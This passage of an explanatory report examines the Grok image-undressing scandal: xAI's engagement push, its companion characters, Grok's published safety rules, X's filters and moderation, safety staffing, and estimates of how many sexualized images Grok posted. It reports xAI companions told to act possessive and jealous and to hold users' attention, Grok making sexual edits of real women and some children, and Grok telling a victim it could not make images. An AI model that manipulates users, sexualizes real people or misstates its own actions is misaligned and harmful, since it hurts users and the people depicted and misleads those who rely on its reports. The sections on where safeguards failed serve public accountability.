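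No published instruction covers how tutors should rate image edits that undress real people. The Grok 4.1 card doesn't include such edits in its examples of banned requests. This omission means little, because the list is illustrative and the card describes a chat model, not the image tool.

xAI could also have made these edits more likely without meaning to. A picture of an invented woman in a bikini may look almost the same as a real woman's photo that Grok has altered to put her in one. If tutors give high ratings to the first, a reward model that judges mainly by appearance will give a high score to the second. To prevent this, the developer needs comparisons in which the picture is equally good but the tutor prefers a refusal because the original photo shows a real person who may not have agreed. Neither xAI nor the workers who spoke to reporters have said whether the human data team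 labeled any comparisons of that kind before December 2025.

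## Musk's push for more use of Grok and the products it shaped

By the summer of 2025 xAI had a commercial reason to make Grok more engaging. Its app ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps. *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, an October 2025 New York Times article by Conger, reports that xAI also claimed in a lawsuit that OpenAI held more than 80 percent of the chatbot market. That figure helped xAI's legal case, but the app rankings also suggest that ChatGPT was far ahead. Siddiqui and colleagues note Musk's claim that Grok ranked low because the major players were colluding against it.

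The rankings understate how many people used Grok, since anyone on X could tag the Grok account without installing the separate app. But they show that far fewer people were seeking out Grok than ChatGPT.

Musk's return to xAI's offices brought longer hours. Some employees were advised not to take vacations in late spring or early summer, and work regularly ran into nights and weekends. According to the Post, he also repeatedly brought up user active seconds in meetings.

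### What user active seconds rewards

Someone who asks one question and someone who talks all evening each add one to a count of daily users. Counting seconds instead gives far more weight to the person who talks all evening, and it can also change which of two replies looks better.

Take an invented example. A user asks how long to boil an egg. One reply gives the time and stops. Another gives a vague range, asks how the user likes eggs and offers to plan the rest of breakfast. Suppose a company tries each reply on a large number of people and gets these results:

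| Invented figures | Reply that settles the question | Reply that prolongs the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the reply itself | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Share of users who continue | 10 percent | 60 percent |
| Extra time for those who continue | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Average time per user | 21 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Share who learn what they asked | 95 percent | 70 percent |

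The average time per person is the time spent on the reply, plus the share of people who continue multiplied by their extra time. That gives 15 + 0.10 × 60 = 21 seconds for the short reply and 15 + 0.60 × 90 = 69 seconds for the long one. The long reply's average is more than three times as high, although fewer people learned what they wanted to know. One person who talks to Grok for two hours adds 7,200 seconds, as much as about 340 people who get the short reply.

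A student who spends an hour with a chatbot on a difficult proof may be getting the help they need. A count of seconds doesn't distinguish that hour from one prolonged by padding, so a careful developer would also test whether users got what they came for. The Post doesn't report whether xAI did this or how it used the measure. xAI could have used it to compare versions of Grok, or made it part of the reward used in training, which would probably have affected Grok's behavior more directly.

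The drive to increase user active seconds is a direct reason to build a flirtatious companion but a weak reason to let users undress strangers in photos, since someone who tags the Grok account under a photo types one line and gets one picture, with little conversation. The Post attributes both products to the same push for popularity. For the images, that argument has to rest on a broader wish for attention and growth.

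### Ani and the other companions

xAI released its first two companions on July 14, 2025, for paying subscribers. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) introduced them as Ani, an anime-style woman, and Rudi, a rude red panda. Valentine, a male character with a vaguely British accent, followed.

In the source code that the Post obtained, xAI told its companion Ani to be possessive and sexual, to expect the user's "undivided adoration", and to swear when jealous. xAI told another companion to form a bond that would leave users wanting more.

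404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported similar instructions, which Grok's website had exposed. For example, xAI instructed a conspiracy theorist character to keep "the human engaged" by asking follow-up questions. That character wasn't sexual, so xAI's interest in holding users' attention extended beyond its erotic products.

According to online guides that Conger cites, the app's Ani and Valentine gave users points for talking at length, sharing their hopes and remembering earlier topics. Users who reached higher levels unlocked more sexual material, including the option to strip Ani down to lingerie. The game rewarded something close to what user active seconds measures.

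One user, Carlos, told Conger that he had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. When he told the chatbot he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations, it swore at him and expressed jealousy. His account fits the instructions the Post later published, so the response was probably not a malfunction. Other users liked the companions. Vivian, who talked to Valentine daily, sometimes for hours, said she was happier and had gone back to writing poetry.

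*Grok and @grok on X* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes tests from November 2025 to January 2026 using accounts that represented teenagers. The testers found that Grok's companion characters sent phone notifications inviting users to resume conversations, including sexual ones. Users who kept up a "streak" of regular use earned new clothing for the character. Companions also compared themselves favorably with the user's real friends, and one readily agreed to talk all night.

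xAI did reserve a milder character for teenagers, called Good Rudi, but in long conversations it began to answer in the adult companions' voices and with explicit content. The age checks were also weak. The app accepted whatever birth year a user entered, and the website asked for none. Common Sense Media attributes the whole design to a profit motive. Its tests can show only how the companions behaved, but together with xAI's own instructions they make a strong case that holding users' attention was a goal.

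Musk's push for user active seconds may have shaped the companions' instructions and rewards, but it was probably not the origin of the idea. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* relays a Wall Street Journal report about a staff meeting in April 2025, where a company lawyer told employees that xAI was developing avatars and needed their biometric data to make the avatars behave like people in conversation. The project was therefore under way before Musk left government in May.

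### "Spicy" mode and the case for adult content

By August 2025 Grok Imagine had a "spicy" mode that let users make sexually explicit pictures and videos, as Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* explains. SpaceX later had to describe the mode to investors as a risk. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's Spicy mode as a risk* quotes a passage in which the company grouped it with features meant to produce "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs".

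xAI's acceptable use policy set limits on paper. It banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and any sexualization of children, according to Gold. Under those rules "spicy" mode was for invented adults. Nor did the December wave depend on it, because users made those pictures by tagging the Grok account on X, with no mode to select. The Post doesn't establish whether the two shared an image model, so training for "spicy" mode may or may not have affected the account's edits.

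In August 2025 Musk defended adult content by posting that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS to succeed. The argument is that people will adopt a new product sooner if it offers sexual material they already want. He also said the companions would strengthen people's real relationships and, "counter-intuitively", raise the birth rate. He offered no evidence for that prediction, and a companion that competes with the user's friends and partner seems more likely to have the opposite effect.

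Musk's broadest argument is about freedom. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he called the effort to stop nonconsensual sexual images an "excuse for censorship". His complaint about excessive limits has some merit. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that safeguards can slow a model down, use more computing power and block harmless requests. An adult who wants an erotic story or a picture of an invented nude figure can reasonably object when a chatbot refuses.

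Alex Cardinell, whose company Nomi AI sells romantic companions, makes a more careful case for such chatbots. He told Conger that many of his customers are divorced or widowed, and that a chatbot can be safer than a date for exploring desire because the user can withdraw consent by closing the app. Cardinell has a commercial interest in this argument, but it rests on consent, and Nomi AI blocks some extreme material. The argument fits xAI's companions less well because they act jealous and track streaks, which makes it harder for users to leave.

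None of these arguments covers the undressing of real people, also because of consent. An adult who talks with Ani has chosen to do so, but an altered photo involves someone else, who can't stop it by closing an app. A commentary in the law and security publication Lawfare made a similar point about the bikini pictures Musk posted, saying that he had chosen to publish images of himself, while the women had not chosen to have theirs published.

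Conger notes that Replika, another companion service, blocked new users from erotic conversations in 2023 after Italian regulators asked whether minors could reach them. In August 2025, 44 US state attorneys general wrote to xAI, Meta and 10 other companies, urging them to protect children from erotic AI content. xAI received this warning four months before the wave of images, though it was about chatbot conversations, not edited photos.

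### Musk's own part

Musk's involvement is clearest with Ani. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Ordered xAI Staff to Hand Over Biometric Data* cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that he personally oversaw the character's development. He also urged his followers to try the companions and shared a clip of Ani dancing in underwear. Since he was this closely involved in one sexual product, he probably also cared about the limits on another, though this is an inference.

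The main named source on Grok more generally is Ashley St. Clair. She told the Post there was "no question" that Musk was closely involved with Grok's programming and outputs, and that he could stop the abuse single-handedly but had refused. She also recalled messages in which he asked engineers for a more "based" Grok. This is the stronger part of her account because she says he showed her the messages, though she said she did not know what "based" meant.

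CNN's January 2026 reporting is more directly about images. The source who told Gold that Musk had complained about Grok Imagine at a staff meeting also said Musk had been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok "for a long time".

By the time of the meeting, Grok Imagine had offered "spicy" mode for months. If the source is right, Musk was objecting to the remaining limits on a tool that already made sexual images. Those may have been limits on images of real people, but they may equally have been filters that blocked innocent requests by mistake. His responsibility depends heavily on which limits he meant.

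Conger and colleagues report that on December 31 Musk shared the bikini picture of himself and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. They date the surge of interest in Grok's image editing to that day, and the number of images Grok posted rose steeply afterward. Musk didn't start the trend, but his account has an enormous audience, and he presented the feature as a joke anyone could join.

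Gold adds that Musk also reposted bikini pictures of other people, including Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. These are more telling than the picture of himself because Gates had presumably not agreed to be shown this way, although a silly picture does little harm to an adult public figure like him. Musk therefore knew around the turn of the year that people were using AI to put others in bikinis without asking them, and he treated it as entertainment. The posts don't show that he knew about the pictures of children, and he later denied being aware of any naked ones.

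### Whether the push worked

Evidence that Musk's push succeeded comes from January 2026, when Grok's daily downloads rose 72 percent, according to Sensor Tower. Musk boasted that Grok was reaching first place in the App Store "in one country after another". Dodds notes that it ranked sixth among free iPhone apps in the United States on February 2, the day of the Post's report.

Musk's long campaign doesn't explain this timing well. Olson (2025) reports in *Elon Musk Is Cashing In On The AI Romance Boom* that after the companions launched, Musk spent the early hours of July 16 promoting Ani and pointing to Grok's climb in the app rankings. That climb evidently didn't last, because Dodds describes the February ranking as a massive improvement since December. The companions also failed to attract the engagement xAI had expected, which frustrated Musk, according to a Financial Times report cited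 by Nolan (2026) in *X-odus*.

An event around the new year, most likely the scandal, explains the jump better. News reports around the world described what Grok could do. Some people probably installed the app to make sexual images, and others out of curiosity. X's restrictions may also have added downloads, since free users who lost image-making on the Grok account on January 8 could still use the app. Daily figures would show whether downloads jumped after that date, but the 72 percent figure only compares two 19-day averages.

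Musk credited the product, posting repeatedly about Grok's new model and rising usage as criticism grew, and contrasting its "up-to-the-second information" with what competitors offered. The new model may have contributed to the rise, since new models do attract users. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX tells investors that downloads of Grok can swing with rivals' releases and its own product updates. The season may have contributed too, since people install apps on phones they get at Christmas. Comparing downloads of ChatGPT and Gemini over the same weeks would help rule out a seasonal effect, but the Post doesn't give those figures.

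X's record engagement is even harder to interpret. On January 6 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the network's history. He did not mention the images, and he was describing X as a whole, where any major news event can raise traffic. Engagement also includes posts by people angry about the images, so it could have risen even if the scandal was driving people away from Grok.

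The number of paying customers, a firmer measure than downloads, grew. SpaceX counted about 0.9 million subscribers to Grok's own paid plans at the end of 2025 and about 1.9 million three months later. The later total includes a plan called SuperGrok Lite, which the earlier one doesn't list, so part of the increase may come from the new plan. Subscribers to X's paid plans, which also gave access to image-making after January 8, rose only from about 4.1 million to 4.4 million. If many users had subscribed to X to make images undressing people, that number would probably have risen more.

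The money was small compared with xAI's costs. Revenue from Grok and X subscriptions was $177 million higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but X's advertising revenue fell by $100 million. SpaceX blames that fall on a rebuild of the advertising system and doesn't mention the scandal. Its AI segment had an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion in the same quarter.

Most X users still did not use Grok. Social Media Today (2026), using SpaceX's first public filing, put Grok's monthly users at about 117 million in March, roughly a fifth of X's 550 million. SpaceX admits that Grok's downloads and activity have fallen at times but does not say when, so it is unclear how many of the people who started using Grok in January stayed.

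## How an editing request became a public image, and where safeguards were thin

Anyone with an X account could take part in the December wave. On December 24, 2025, X's website began showing an "Edit image" button on pictures that other people had posted. DW dates the button only to late December, but PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces a user's complaint about it from the 24th and a post by Musk, dated the 25th, inviting people to try it. Futurism puts Musk's announcement on the 24th, and time zones may explain the difference.

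The button appeared when a user moved the mouse over a picture. The user typed a change into a text box, and Grok returned the new version in seconds. In the video Musk shared, someone adds two children to a photo of a couple. X had switched the feature on for everyone's pictures, with no way to opt out. PiunikaWeb (2025) noted that users were not notified when someone edited a picture they had posted.

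Much of this was older than the coverage suggested. The Decoder had reported an "Edit Image" button appearing on X in the spring. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) notes that X's mobile app had offered the same function since at least April, in a menu that opened when a user pressed and held a picture. Few people would have found it there. The Post writes that xAI merged its editing tools into X in December, but this widened access to a function that already existed.

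X may also have dropped a payment requirement. In January 2026, the lawyer Sophia Rios filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI on behalf of a woman in South Carolina. It alleges that at first only paying users could get images by tagging Grok, and that X opened this to everyone on December 24. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes the features as free at first, with daily limits.

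Creative Bloq found that people who used the button could download the edited picture or share it on X. When people tagged the Grok account instead, it posted the edit as a public reply, and Gold traces the wave to people discovering in late December that they could do this. The button may therefore have mattered mostly as an advertisement for Grok's image editing. Futurism reports that the undressing trend took off between December 28 and 31, a few days after Musk promoted the feature.

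David Thiel, the former Stanford researcher, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok "is just completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works". The Grok account published its own edits, and it worked on photos already on X, so users did not have to supply one. Pictures from an ordinary editing service usually end up on another company's site, which has its own rules and filters, but on X one company was responsible for every step.

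### Who is asking, and whose photo it is

Suppose a woman posts a photo of herself fully dressed, and a stranger replies, tagging Grok and asking it to put her in a bikini. Before any AI model processes the request, X knows which account posted the photo and which is asking for the edit. X could have limited sexual edits to requests from the account that posted the photo.

Gold cites Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, which found that the trend may have started when adult-content creators asked Grok for sexualized pictures of themselves as marketing. Other users then made similar requests about women who had given no sign of consent. Comparing accounts would have separated most of the creators' requests from the others. This check would have failed where someone had posted another person's photo, but it needs no image recognition and costs almost nothing. The many edits made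 for strangers show that X either had no such check or did not apply it to those edits.

Roboin partly defends the feature. X's terms of service license the company to modify and distribute what users post and to pass that right on, so users have arguably agreed to let others edit their pictures. But a license from whoever posted a photo is not consent from the person in it, who may not even have an account. X later added a setting to block edits, though Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* explains that it stops only requests made by tagging Grok in a reply.

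### Grok's written instructions

Filtering requests with word lists takes little computing power, but users can rephrase a blocked request, and a swimwear shop uses many of the same words as a harasser. Developers therefore also rely on the chatbot to interpret requests, based on its training and standing instructions.

xAI publishes many of Grok's instructions. Lawyers led by Annika Martin quote a version from November 6, 2025 in another *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in March for three plaintiffs from Tennessee. A GitHub user, pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted a fuller copy by December 9, and its wording matches what the lawyers quote.

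Under these rules, Grok was to refuse a request only if it showed "clear intent" to engage in a listed activity. The list covered CSAM, including fictional depictions, along with violent crime, hacking and weapons. It did not include sexual images of adults made without their consent. Grok was also to "assume good intent", treat users as adults without lecturing them, and enforce no other content policies.

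The rules give Grok no reason to refuse the stranger's request. Their list of prohibitions omits undressing an adult, and Grok was not supposed to add rules of its own. The assumption of good intent, which drew much of the criticism, hardly matters here, because the user has no forbidden purpose for Grok to suspect.

The assumption matters a great deal if the person in the photo might be a child. CSAM is on the list, so Grok has to decide whether the request clearly aims at it, and the instructions add that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean underage. People do call grown women girls, and a 19-year-old is a teenager, so a chatbot that refused every request containing these words would refuse many lawful ones. But a photo also gives the model a face and a body to judge from, and a wrong guess in the user's favor can sexualize a real child.

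xAI's acceptable use policy thus forbade users to make pornographic likenesses of real people, while the company left this off Grok's list and told Grok not to enforce additional policies. Its current *Acceptable Use Policy* still speaks to the user, who is to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect the company's guardrails. A rule of that kind lets xAI suspend someone afterward, but it doesn't stop the picture.

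The same priorities appear in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, the day Musk shared the bikini picture of himself. It describes a "basic refusal policy" for requests that show clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others. xAI reserves "heightened safeguards" for large-scale violence, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Those risks deserve the stronger protection, but editing a photo to undress an adult fell at best under the basic policy, and the framework left open whether it counted as a crime that risks severe harm.

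Rios quotes another published instruction, for Grok 4.1, which placed no restrictions on adult sexual content unless they were specified elsewhere. She is right that the instructions she cites contain nothing against sexual deepfakes of adult women. But she goes too far in concluding that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make whatever adult content users requested. The instruction permitted adult sexual content but did not order Grok to undress real people, and Grok generally refused to show full nudity.

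Published instructions may also differ from those in use. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noticed that a line blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that month was missing from the published history, and he called xAI's manual process for updating it inadequate. The copy by pre63 comes from the Grok 4 chatbot, and the Grok account on X may have followed other instructions. Still, the copy suggests that edits had one check fewer than new images. Grok was to ask for confirmation if a user seemed to want a new image, but it could edit an existing image on instruction without asking.

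### Checks on the photo and on the result

After Grok accepts the request, it sends the request to an image model. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the model as Aurora. At this point a developer can check the original photo. The software doesn't need to identify the woman, because a photograph of a person nearly always shows someone real. A developer can therefore refuse every sexual edit of a photographed person, although this also blocks a few harmless edits.

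Age is harder to screen for because software estimates it from appearance, and a 17-year-old can look older than a 20-year-old. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that developers can "absolutely" build a scan for whether an image contains a child and have the AI behave more cautiously if it does. But to catch most minors, the developer has to set the cutoff well above 18, so the scan will treat many young adults as children. The errors matter less if the developer bans sexual edits of all real people, because the AI then refuses the edit even when the scan mistakes a teenager for an adult.

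A second check can come after the edit. An image classifier, a model trained to sort pictures into categories, scores the result, and the system withholds the image if the score is too high. Grok typically withheld nudity but not revealing clothes, so something must have been enforcing that limit. It could have been a classifier, Grok's training or both. Rios allows for this when she alleges that xAI "did not use or did not effectively use" a classifier.

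Several checks are much safer than one, provided they fail in different ways. If three checks each miss one forbidden picture in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one forbidden picture in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three test only for nudity, every bikini picture passes, however accurate the software is. The December images look more like the result of a shared gap like this than a series of unrelated misses.

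For images of children, one of Gold's sources questioned whether xAI was still using outside detection software from Thorn and Hive. The source said relying on Grok itself for those checks could be riskier, but did not report that the outside checks had stopped. A Thorn spokesperson said Thorn no longer worked directly with X, though that may not apply to xAI's image tools. Hive did not answer CNN.

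Developers normally also have people attack a system before launch to find its weaknesses, which is called red teaming. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS that US law makes no exception for research or testing that produces illegal imagery, so developers who test for child sexual abuse material work "with one hand tied behind their backs". This difficulty may excuse some failures involving children, but it doesn't explain the failure with adults, because any xAI employee could lawfully have uploaded a picture of himself and asked Grok to show him in a bikini.

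### Publication and X's moderation

X could still have sent the finished picture only to the requester, or held it until a person had reviewed it. DW reports that Reuters counted 102 public requests to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on January 2. Reviewing that many pictures at half a minute each would take 51 minutes, so X would have needed five or six people working without a break to keep up with those requests, and far more at busier times. Private delivery would have cost less and prevented the public humiliation, but the requester would still have had the picture.

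There is no sign that xAI held these pictures back. Sources at both companies told Gold that X's safety team had little to no oversight of what the Grok account posted. In practice, moderation began once an image was public.

One of X's main defenses against child abuse images was hash matching, which can't recognize new images. Software reduces each image to a short fingerprint, or hash. In one simple version, it shrinks the picture to a grid of gray squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbor to the right. This gives eight comparisons per row, or 64 in all. Resizing a picture changes only a few of the results, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half. The software can therefore declare a match with a known image when, for example, no more than 10 of the 64 results differ.

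The systems that platforms use are more sophisticated, but they too compare each upload with the fingerprints of images already confirmed as illegal. If Grok sexualizes a family photo of a child at the beach, the resulting image is new, so its fingerprint isn't in any database. The fingerprint may resemble that of the original photo, but the original is lawful and isn't in the database either. The software therefore finds no match, even when it works as designed.

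Once a reviewer confirms that a new image is illegal, hash matching can use its fingerprint to block copies, but another edit of the same photo may be different enough not to match. Martin and colleagues overstate what hash matching can do when they list it among the standard tools for blocking newly generated content. It would help mainly by catching a user who uploads a known abuse image for Grok to alter.

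X has other automated tools. *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (Duong, 2026) notes that the company's description of its enforcement mentions machine learning and, since January, AI models. Such software can judge an unfamiliar picture, but at this stage it has less information than Grok had when it made the edit. Grok had the original photo and the stranger's request, which contain the evidence of abuse. X permits pornography, and pictures of women in bikinis are common there, so the edited image alone may give no reason for removal.

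Otherwise, victims had to report the images themselves. Rios's client says she posted a photo of herself on January 2 and found the next morning that Grok had put her in a revealing bikini. She reported the image several times a day. X first refused to remove it, then took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had viewed it. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it could not make images. These are allegations, but other reports of X's moderation are similar. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how the watchdog AlgorithmWatch reported a post advertising software to digitally undress neighbors and acquaintances, and X replied that the post broke no rules.

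X's first public statements also left out most of the people affected. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* notes that X's safety account addressed CSAM, although fake intimate images of adults are illegal in many countries too.

### The people responsible for safety

xAI had few people who could close these gaps. Its AI safety team had two or three members, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Norman Mu, a senior employee, posted on July 24, 2025 that xAI "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for the team, Rios notes. When someone asked in mock surprise whether xAI did safety, he answered, "working on it". Grok Imagine launched 11 days after his post, and by the end of the year Mu was no longer at the company.

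Months after xAI bought X, the X safety teams that repeatedly warned managers had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact, two people told the Post. The people who best understood how abuse spreads on the network couldn't change the model, and the few who could were hard to find. Responsibility for the Grok account was split between xAI, which built the system that wrote its posts, and X, which was supposed to moderate posts.

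X had also laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to a November report by The Information that Gold cites. The Information also reported that X employees feared Grok's image tool could spread illegal or harmful images. If this was in the same November report, as Gold's account suggests, it is better evidence of the warnings than anything former employees said in February, because the employees could not have been speaking with hindsight. A June post on X complaining about Grok's edits of women's photos had also drawn more than 27 million views.

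In early December, three senior employees announced that they were leaving xAI. Gold names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Mu, who led safety work in post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led post-training for Grok's personality and behavior. The departures came around the time of the meeting at which Musk is said to have complained about limits on Grok Imagine, but neither CNN nor the Post gives the employees' reasons. There is also no evidence that any of them had tried to stop the December launch. Their departures left xAI with less experience to draw on when the feature went wrong over the holidays.

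On January 1, eight days after the button appeared, an X user complained that the feature worked on children. Parsa Tajik, a member of xAI's technical staff, thanked the user and replied that the team was "looking into further tightening" its guardrails.

Staff kept leaving, and Nolan reported in February that half of xAI's founding team had gone, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. Futurism, citing The Verge, quotes one former employee who called safety a "dead org at xAI" and another who said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the image model or the chatbot. The second claim is literally false, because Grok refused full nudity and xAI had rules and filters against CSAM, but it is more believable as a description of how much influence safety staff had. Also in February, Musk reorganized the company into four areas, which *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* lists as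 the main Grok model and voice, coding, Imagine, and a project to imitate whole companies in software. Safety was not one of them, consistent with Musk's view that it was everyone's job.

xAI did start hiring after the scandal. The Post found advertisements for safety roles and for a manager to handle requests from law enforcement. One new engineer would build models "to detect and remediate violative content", including in child safety. The company may have been expanding tools it already had, so the advertisement doesn't prove that they were missing in December. But it was recruiting for this work only after the images had spread.

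### What xAI has not disclosed about its filters

Nobody outside the company can say which safeguard failed. Pfefferkorn told Landers and colleagues that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems, and Common Sense Media gave Grok its worst rating for transparency, citing unclear safety practices and weak oversight. In the lawsuits, lawyers confidently describe missing filters, but they are inferring this from the images.

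Grok refused the most direct requests to undress people after the press coverage in May but granted them in December, and this change is the hardest thing to explain. xAI may have decided to loosen a filter, which would fit the reports of Musk's impatience with restrictions. Neglect could also explain it. A new model or a new route for edits may have bypassed the old filter without anyone noticing, which would fit a company with almost no one assigned to check. Or the repair in May may have covered only certain phrases and never stopped requests for bikinis.

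Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that in mid-January X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. xAI evidently thought it could build such a filter within three weeks of the launch. It has not said whether anyone proposed one before December 24, or whether anyone tested the button on a photo of a person before X switched it on.

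## How many sexualized images Grok made

X and xAI, the companies best placed to count the images, have released almost no figures. Canada's privacy commissioner asked them how many harmful or nonconsensual pictures Grok had made of adults and of minors. X said that by March 6, 2026 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images on the Grok app and website. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) includes both answers but no estimate of the total.

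The figures in the news, as high as three million, come from outsiders. They collected pictures that the Grok account had posted publicly on X and mostly used AI models to sort them. Their results make it very likely that Grok posted more than a million sexualized images in under two weeks. The number showing children is much less certain, and nobody has measured how many pictures were made without the subject's consent.

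### The early counts

In an early count around the end of December, the AI-detection company Copyleaks briefly reviewed the pictures Grok was posting and estimated that it posted about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute.

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) counted 102 bikini requests to Grok in ten minutes on January 2. Most targeted young women. Grok complied fully with at least 21 requests and partly with seven more, or about 27 percent. That is far below the 90 percent that one xAI worker estimated for the Post, but most of the requests had vanished from X within 90 minutes, so the reporters may have missed some of Grok's answers.

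On January 7, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a much larger number from a 24-hour analysis by Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes. She found that the Grok account was posting about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. TechSpot (2026) dates her analysis to January 5 and 6 and adds that she classed 85 percent of Grok's images as sexualized.

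If that share applies to the same day, Grok posted about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, or 190,000 a day. The New York Times later put the average for the period at about 490,000 a day. Oh may have picked a quiet day, but she more likely captured only part of what Grok posted. In that case, her hourly figure is too low, and her 85 percent could be wrong in either direction, depending on which images she missed.

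*Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, examined 1,625 requests to edit pictures of men or women, gathered during one hour on January 7. About 72 percent concerned women, and 98 percent of those were sexual. However, X had restricted access to its data, so the analysts had to search by keyword. A search for the words that abusers use will mostly find abuse, so the 98 percent doesn't represent Grok's images in general.

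### The three large samples

Three groups used samples large enough to describe Grok's output as a whole. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, came first. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, each published an estimate on January 22.

| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
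|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| How they sorted them | Google's Gemini, with a check of 100 images by hand | One AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, with a check of some posts by hand | An AI tool |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualized imagery of women | A photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing; also images showing sexual fluids |
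| Share that counted | 53 percent | At least 41 percent | 65 percent |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* is the source for CCDH's definition. Engadget gives January 9 as the end of the period, but CCDH's per-minute average is based on 11 days, which fits an end date of January 8.

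The Times applied the share it found for January 1 to 7 to a slightly longer period, December 31 to January 8. Both the Times and CCDH needed a total for everything Grok had posted. The Times took its total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. If that total is 10 percent too high, the estimate of 1.8 million is too, even if the AI models sorted the sample correctly.

### From 101 pictures to 23,338

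CCDH's headline numbers are simple multiplications. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results: 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualized, and 101 of those probably showed children. The published estimates imply that Grok posted about 4,621,000 images in all. Each picture in the sample therefore stands for about 231 others like it:

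12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualized images

101 × 231 ≈ 23,300 sexualized images of children

CCDH's unrounded figures are 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 of children. Over the 11 days, that averages 190 sexualized images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds. Grok's output changed enormously during that period. On a day with 600,000 images, close to the highest daily rate the Times reported, Grok would have made about 270 sexualized images a minute if 65 percent of its images were sexualized.

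CCDH's estimate of 23,338 is based on only 101 pictures of children, so it is not precise to five digits. A different random sample of 20,000 images would have contained a somewhat different number. For rare items like these, the count typically varies between samples by about its square root, here about 10. Statisticians usually allow for twice that on either side, which gives 81 to 121 pictures in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images when multiplied by 231.

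This problem barely affects the larger estimate, which covers all sexualized images. The same kind of calculation gives a range of 2.97 million to 3.03 million, a margin of about 1 percent.

Besides sampling error, the images may have been sorted wrongly. CCDH's sample contained almost 12,900 sexualized images that it did not count as showing children. If an AI tool mistook only one in 500 adults in such pictures for a child, it would add about 26 false cases, a quarter of the 101 counted as showing children, unless a person caught them. Scaled up, that would be about 6,000 images. It is just as possible that the count is too low. The Independent reported that the category meant people "clearly under the age of 18", which leaves out teenagers who could pass for adults.

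Bouchaud's figures for children are lower, although news reports often made them sound higher. The widely quoted 2 percent, about 400 images, covers everyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Some of them looked 18, which would make them adults. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women, some very young, in minimal attire. A later AI Forensics policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), notes that the people in the 2 percent, who included children under five, were not necessarily in minimal attire.

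Bouchaud's 30 in 20,000 is 0.15 percent, compared with CCDH's 0.5 percent. At Bouchaud's rate, the 4.6 million images in CCDH's period would have included about 7,000 of this kind, or hundreds a day. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two rates. CCDH also counted sexual poses and did not limit the category to girls, and most of its period came after the trend had taken off, when users may have been asking for worse images.

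Neither group counted nudity separately, so these figures don't test Musk's statement that he knew of no naked underage images.

Engadget reports that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15, a week after the sampled period ended. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct URL could still open its image.

### Why 41, 53 and 65 percent can all be right

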